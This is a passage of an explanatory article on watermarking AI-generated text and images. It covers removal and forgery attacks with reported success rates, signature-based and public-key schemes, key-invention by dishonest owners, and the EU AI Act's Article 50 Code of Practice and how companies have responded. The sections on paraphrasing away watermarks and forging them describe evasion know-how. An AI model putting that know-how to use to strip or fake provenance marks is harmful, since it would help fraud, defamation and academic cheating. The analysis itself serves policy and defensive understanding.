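The same approach worked on images. The average p-value rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature, and from 0.00002 to 0.21 for an older watermark used with Stable Diffusion, with small losses in quality. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the model making the changes was not much weaker than the models being attacked. The test also predates Gaussian Shading and the PRC watermark, which the SoK paper rates as more robust than Stable Signature, though without giving numbers. The SoK paper also gives no robustness figures for audio, citing only a 2024 benchmark, *AudioMarkBench*.

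*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves that no image watermarking scheme can simultaneously be undetectable, reliably detect the images it marked, rarely flag others, and survive every change that preserves image quality.

Weak watermarks can still be useful. According to the SoK paper, most users are unlikely to try to remove the mark, especially if being detected does them no harm. A company that wants to keep AI-generated pages out of its training data can therefore filter out many of them by checking for watermarks. Zhang and colleagues add that even a removable mark makes cheating or misinformation less convenient. But a student who expects a check has a reason to paraphrase, and judging by the figures above, this often works, so a missing watermark is poor evidence that a person wrote the essay.

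### Forgery

A forger might want a defamatory article to be attributed to a company's model. A low false positive rate doesn't prevent this, because Definition 3.4 covers only content that is independent of the key. A forger can first collect thousands of watermarked responses and learn from them which choices the key makes more likely.

Jovanović and colleagues tried forging watermarks using 30,000 responses from a watermarked model. More than 80% of their forgeries for the leading green-red schemes were well written and fooled a detector set to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. For SynthID-Text the figure was 4%, rising to 15% with 90,000 responses. A different SynthID-Text detector, which also learns what the model's writing looks like, cut the 15% to 5%. Given enough text, a separate test could often find statistical traces in the forgeries.

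SynthID-Text is harder to forge partly because its signal at each token depends on the four preceding tokens, so a forger has far more contexts to learn and sees each one less often. This dependence also makes the watermark easier to remove, because each edit spoils the signal for more of the tokens that follow.

Image watermarks can also be forged. The SoK paper describes work by Saberi and colleagues, who trained a substitute detector on watermarked and unwatermarked images and used it to make ordinary images look watermarked. The real detector often classified these forgeries as watermarked too. Tree-Ring is particularly vulnerable because a neural network can easily learn its pattern. An undetectable watermark should resist such learning, since anything an outsider could learn about the key would also reveal the watermark.

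A simpler kind of forgery requires no learning. Suppose a model writes a 200-token news summary that includes the sentence "The mayor rejected the bribe", and someone changes "rejected" to "accepted". This edit lowers the expected z-score only from 5.66 to about 5.6, so the detector still flags the text. A robust detector is supposed to flag text after small edits, but here the result seems to show that the model libelled the mayor.

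### Separating detection from attribution

Definition 3.6 rules out this kind of forgery. The attacker gets the attribution key, sends the watermarked model as many prompts as they like, and then produces some content x. The scheme is unforgeable if, for every efficient attacker,

Pr[Attribute(x) = true and x is not one of the responses received]

is negligible. Even a changed comma makes x a new text, so Attribute has to reject it. No single algorithm can meet this definition and also survive edits.

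This is why the SoK paper keeps Detect and Attribute separate, though both can check the same generated content. A teacher checking whether a model was probably involved would use Detect, while someone who wants to blame the model's owner would need Attribute. Claude's watermark suits only the first use, since Anthropic says it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

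*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) presents a watermark that anyone can check. This is useful when the text is private, or when the company that would otherwise control the detector is the one accused. The scheme uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify with a public key. The model writes an opening block normally. The software then signs a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of that block and hides the signature in the text that follows. To hide each bit, it regenerates the next short block until that block's hash gives the right bit, which takes two tries on average. Error correction handles passages where the model has too little choice of words.

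Under their definition, any text that passes must share a long enough run of tokens with genuine output. Someone could still add invented sentences around a genuine signed passage, but the SoK paper says the scheme is easy to extend to meet Definition 3.6.

The main drawback is the length of text required. If the encoded signature has 300 bits and each bit needs a block of four tokens, one signed passage takes 1,204 tokens. The guarantee requires an unbroken run of twice that length, and an edit inside a signed passage can invalidate its signature. The SoK paper lists a public scheme that is both efficient and strongly robust as an open problem.

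Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, address the conflict by counting a text as forged only if it is far from everything the model wrote for the attacker. Their scheme signs a hash that lets the verifier check whether two blocks are close, and each block carries the previous block's signature. The scheme also protects honest users who read watermarked answers and then write something substantially different. Definition 3.4 doesn't cover these users, because their text is no longer independent of the key.

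The altered sentence about the mayor would still pass under this scheme, but a version of the scheme can also recover the original passage, so a reader could see that the model wrote "rejected". That seems more useful than a yes-or-no result. The construction is theoretical, and it tolerates substitutions but not insertions or deletions that shift the rest of the text.

Milis and colleagues offer a more practical compromise. Their software chooses at random between two keys for each token, and the company publishes only one of them. Genuine text scores about equally well under both keys, but a forger who relies on the public detector raises only the public score, and the gap between the scores reveals the forgery. Checking for this gap caught most forgeries by attackers who ignored the second key. However, when attackers with token-level scores deliberately kept the gap small, up to 45% of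 their forgeries also passed the company's private checks, which is far too many if the result will be used to blame someone. When the public detector answered only yes or no, attackers without a learned copy of the watermark succeeded at a rate close to chance, so this kind of detector looks safer to publish.

### Invented keys

A dishonest key owner could also take a picture that someone else drew, make up a key under which the detector flags it, and present that key as proof that their model generated the picture. The SoK paper says this is possible with many existing schemes.

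The false positive rate gives no protection against an owner who picks the key after seeing the picture. If 1 in 1,000 random keys flags the picture, the owner will need to try about 1,000 keys on average to find one that does, though some schemes may allow a faster way.

The SoK paper's remedy for certain schemes is to make the owner publish a commitment to the key, which is a cryptographic value that fixes the key without revealing it. When the owner later reveals the key, anyone can check that it matches the commitment. The commitment has to be older than the disputed picture. The number of keys also has to be small, because an owner who commits to 1,000 keys and reveals only the convenient one has the same advantage as before.

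## What watermarks can do for AI disclosure laws

The SoK paper finds the laws and bills it reviews vague about the technology. It argues that lawmakers should understand how existing schemes differ and require only what those schemes can do. The usefulness of watermarks also depends on wide adoption. They would help readers tell human work from AI output if all AI content carried one. Companies would also need common standards, which the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium, has called for.

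### Five uses with different needs

The paper lists five uses for watermarks. The easiest is keeping AI output out of training data. Models trained on their own output can get worse over time (model collapse), so developers want to filter such text out of the web pages they collect. A fragile watermark is enough, because people who post AI-written pages have little reason to remove it. The detector has to use little compute and rarely miss unedited output, but a false positive only removes one good page from the training data.

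A student can lose a degree over a false positive in a cheating case. Teachers therefore need a very low false positive rate for every kind of writing, including writing in a second language. They also need a robust watermark, because students have a reason to paraphrase. Teachers can still use a fragile watermark to catch students who paste in an answer unchanged.

Watermarks are harder to use against fraud. Scam campaigns usually send similar messages to many people, which makes them easy to filter, but a language model can write a different message for each victim. A watermark would again give filters a shared trait to detect. However, scammers can choose their model and rework its output, so nearly every capable model would need a watermark, and the watermark would have to survive deliberate removal. Honest businesses also write emails with AI, so a watermark alone couldn't identify a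 scam.

Misinformation raises the same problems, and readers would also like to treat a missing mark as evidence that content isn't AI-generated. They can do that only if almost all AI content has a mark that is hard to remove. Tracing a false story to a particular user or model version also requires a mark that carries a message and that outsiders can't forge.

For attribution, unforgeability matters most. A customer may want proof that an image came from a model trained on licensed data, or someone may accuse a company's model of writing a libel. If a scheme meets Definition 3.6, a positive result from Attribute is strong evidence that the content came from the model. A negative result shows only that the text isn't an exact copy of a marked response, so the model may still have written an earlier version of it.

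### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. A later amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

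The EU AI Act is an example of the vagueness that the SoK paper criticizes. It requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but doesn't define those terms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June, gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. But signatories get more predictable treatment, because the Commission says enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the Code.

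Signatories generally have to mark content with both digitally signed metadata, which records in the file that AI made or altered the content, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text, such as a chatbot answer copied into an email, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text in a PDF or Word file needs both. The Code exempts text under 200 tokens because watermarks aren't yet reliable in passages that short, though it says the threshold will probably fall.

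The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, and labels that follow it are called content credentials. They can record who made a picture, when, and with what tools, but a screenshot or a change of file format can strip them out. A watermark usually carries less information but may last longer, which is why OpenAI recommends using both where possible.

The Code's two layers, a signature and a watermark, resemble the SoK paper's split between attribution and detection. A signature ties an exact file to its source and stops matching if someone alters the file, while a watermark tolerates some changes but is easier to forge. Plain text has only the watermark, so under the Code it has no secure form of attribution. The signature-based text watermarks described earlier could fill this gap, but they need much longer passages.

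Signatories also have to provide a detector, normally for free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run, but regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free access. The detector must be available to the general public if they may see the content. Plain text is again an exception because its watermark is less reliable, so signatories may for now restrict the detector to verified experts from groups like those above.

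By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people don't have to try every company's detector in turn. Trying them all would also make false positives more likely. If someone ran one text through 20 unrelated detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false flag would be 18%. Companies can use a standard interface that routes queries, run a shared detector, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content, or find a comparable solution. A signpost would identify the right detector and avoid the extra tests. It would also reveal that the content is marked, so a watermarking system that used a signpost couldn't be undetectable under Definition 3.3.

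### The Code's requirements and the paper's properties

Only two of the Code's four requirements have a close match among the SoK paper's properties:

| Requirement | What signatories have to do | Closest property in the SoK paper |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | provide results that people can access and understand | none |
| Reliable | show low error rates on varied content | false positive rate, and detection of unedited output |
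| Robust | withstand ordinary processing and assess deliberate attacks | robustness, and partly unforgeability |
| Interoperable | make detection work across companies | none |

The Code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against internal ones. These tests measure error rates over samples of content, whereas Definition 3.4 measures them over random keys, so the test results hold only for the kinds of writing in the samples.

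The European Commission's Code names the kinds of processing a watermark should survive, as the SoK paper says a definition of robustness must. They include compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and for text, word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation. The Code counts paraphrasing as ordinary processing, which is ambitious because paraphrasers often remove text watermarks. The qualifier "to the extent technically feasible" protects companies from an impossible standard but makes it hard to tell which failures would break the rules.

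The Code also covers forgery under robustness. Signatories must assess attacks that copy or modify a mark, and measure whether their detectors can identify tampering meant to misrepresent where content came from. (The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) puts difficulty of forging under reliability instead.) But the Code has no equivalent of Definition 3.6 and doesn't require a separate attribution test. For plain text, a detector that tolerates small edits will also accept the altered sentence about the mayor.

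The Code also sets no quality standard for marked output, except that people must not be able to perceive the watermark. A company could choose a distortion-free scheme or one that slightly changes the model's word choices.

### Who marks text, and who can check it

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission's list. Of these, 103 signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other section covers visible labels on deepfakes and some published text. The image generator Midjourney and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek are not on the list. The Act also covers companies that serve the EU but have not signed the Code.

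Anthropic says it watermarks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The mark also appears when customers use supported Claude models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anyone can use a free tool to check files for Claude's content credentials, but Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview, for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and for some businesses that must check their own output.

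Google is opening its detector for images, video and audio to everyone, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in promoting interoperable watermarking tools based on SynthID.

Even developers have struggled to find out whether Google watermarks text. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small European game asked whether text from the Gemini API is watermarked, because the answer affected how the game could comply with Article 50. The first person to reply said no, then later corrected the answer to yes. According to a further reply, no public tool can check text from Google's hosted models, and Google is developing one but has no release date to share. The open-source SynthID-Text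 detector works only for people who run their own models with their own keys. The game's text may therefore be watermarked, but its maker has no way to confirm this.

OpenAI announced a phased rollout of its text watermark on 5 October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The watermark is called textGrain, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Developers could opt in immediately. Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would be watermarked in the EU within weeks. Researchers get access to the detector first.

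None of these three companies has announced a public text detector. The Code allows this, but a university may then be able to check an essay when the student who wrote it can't. The student could at least ask for the digitally signed result that the Code requires detectors to offer on request. The result includes a timestamp and a fingerprint of the submitted text, so it can show which version the university tested.

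### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a public detector. It does not require either for text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply. China already required prominent labels on AI content that might mislead the public. Its newer labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also require hidden labels in file metadata, and encourage but do not require watermarks.

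### What a positive or negative result proves

OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Suppose a university checks 1,000 passages of this length, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them with the watermark on. The detector would flag about 80 of those and 9 of the other 900, so about one flag in ten would be wrong. If ChatGPT had written only 10 of the passages, the detector would flag about 8 of them and 10 others, so most flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more of ChatGPT's text.

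Even a correct flag shows only that a model was involved. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, although the ideas and structure are the original author's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could get them marked as AI content. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes few words and may leave too little signal to detect, but this doesn't address translation or heavy rewriting. A detector also can't determine whether a student who had an essay translated has cheated, because that depends on the rules of the course.

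A negative result is usually weaker evidence. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. If that rate applied to all 100 ChatGPT passages in the first example, an unflagged passage would still have an 8.5% chance of being ChatGPT's, barely less than the 10% before the check. The check also covers only ChatGPT, not other companies' models.

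### Open models

Most text watermarks are added by the software that samples each token. Someone who downloads an open model can run it with ordinary sampling software, and the text will have no watermark. A watermark built into the model, like Stable Signature for images, is harder to avoid, but someone with the model's parameters can retrain the model to remove it.

The Code does little about this. It encourages but doesn't require model makers to embed watermarks at the model level. Signatories generally have to prohibit users from tampering with metadata marks, but for open-source models they only need to say in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice. Many people will still use hosted chatbots with the watermark on, which helps with filtering training data but not with catching a scammer who chose an open model to avoid detection.

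### Privacy

The SoK paper presents user-specific messages in watermarks as a useful way to trace text. These messages could also expose a whistleblower who used a chatbot to polish an anonymous complaint. If the watermark contained an account number, anyone with the decoding key could link the complaint to the account.

Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat. Outsiders can't easily verify this, because they don't have the key. The Code doesn't require user IDs, and it tells signatories who add richer metadata to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. The Code also protects people who use the detectors. Companies must delete submitted content immediately after the check and may keep only minimal records for security.

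### Who bears the burden

Critics can fairly object that the rules mainly burden honest users. A translator who uses Claude openly gets a marked text and may have to explain it to a client, while a propagandist can paraphrase the output or switch to an open model. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, adds that the public gains little, since someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only a machine can read. Massin, who announced Google's decision to sign the Code, worries instead that too many overlapping labels and disclosures will confuse people.

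The Commission argues that people increasingly can't tell AI content from human work, which damages trust and makes fraud, impersonation and large-scale manipulation easier. Its rules rely on disclosure as well as hidden marks. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did. Organisations that publish AI text on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Code provides an optional "AI" icon for these disclosures.

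Hidden marks are a poor defence against a determined fraudster, but they are more useful when nobody is trying to deceive. A person may share an AI-generated picture without knowing where it came from, and a social network could read the mark and add a label automatically. For this to work, platforms have to preserve the marks and check for them, which the Code encourages but doesn't require.
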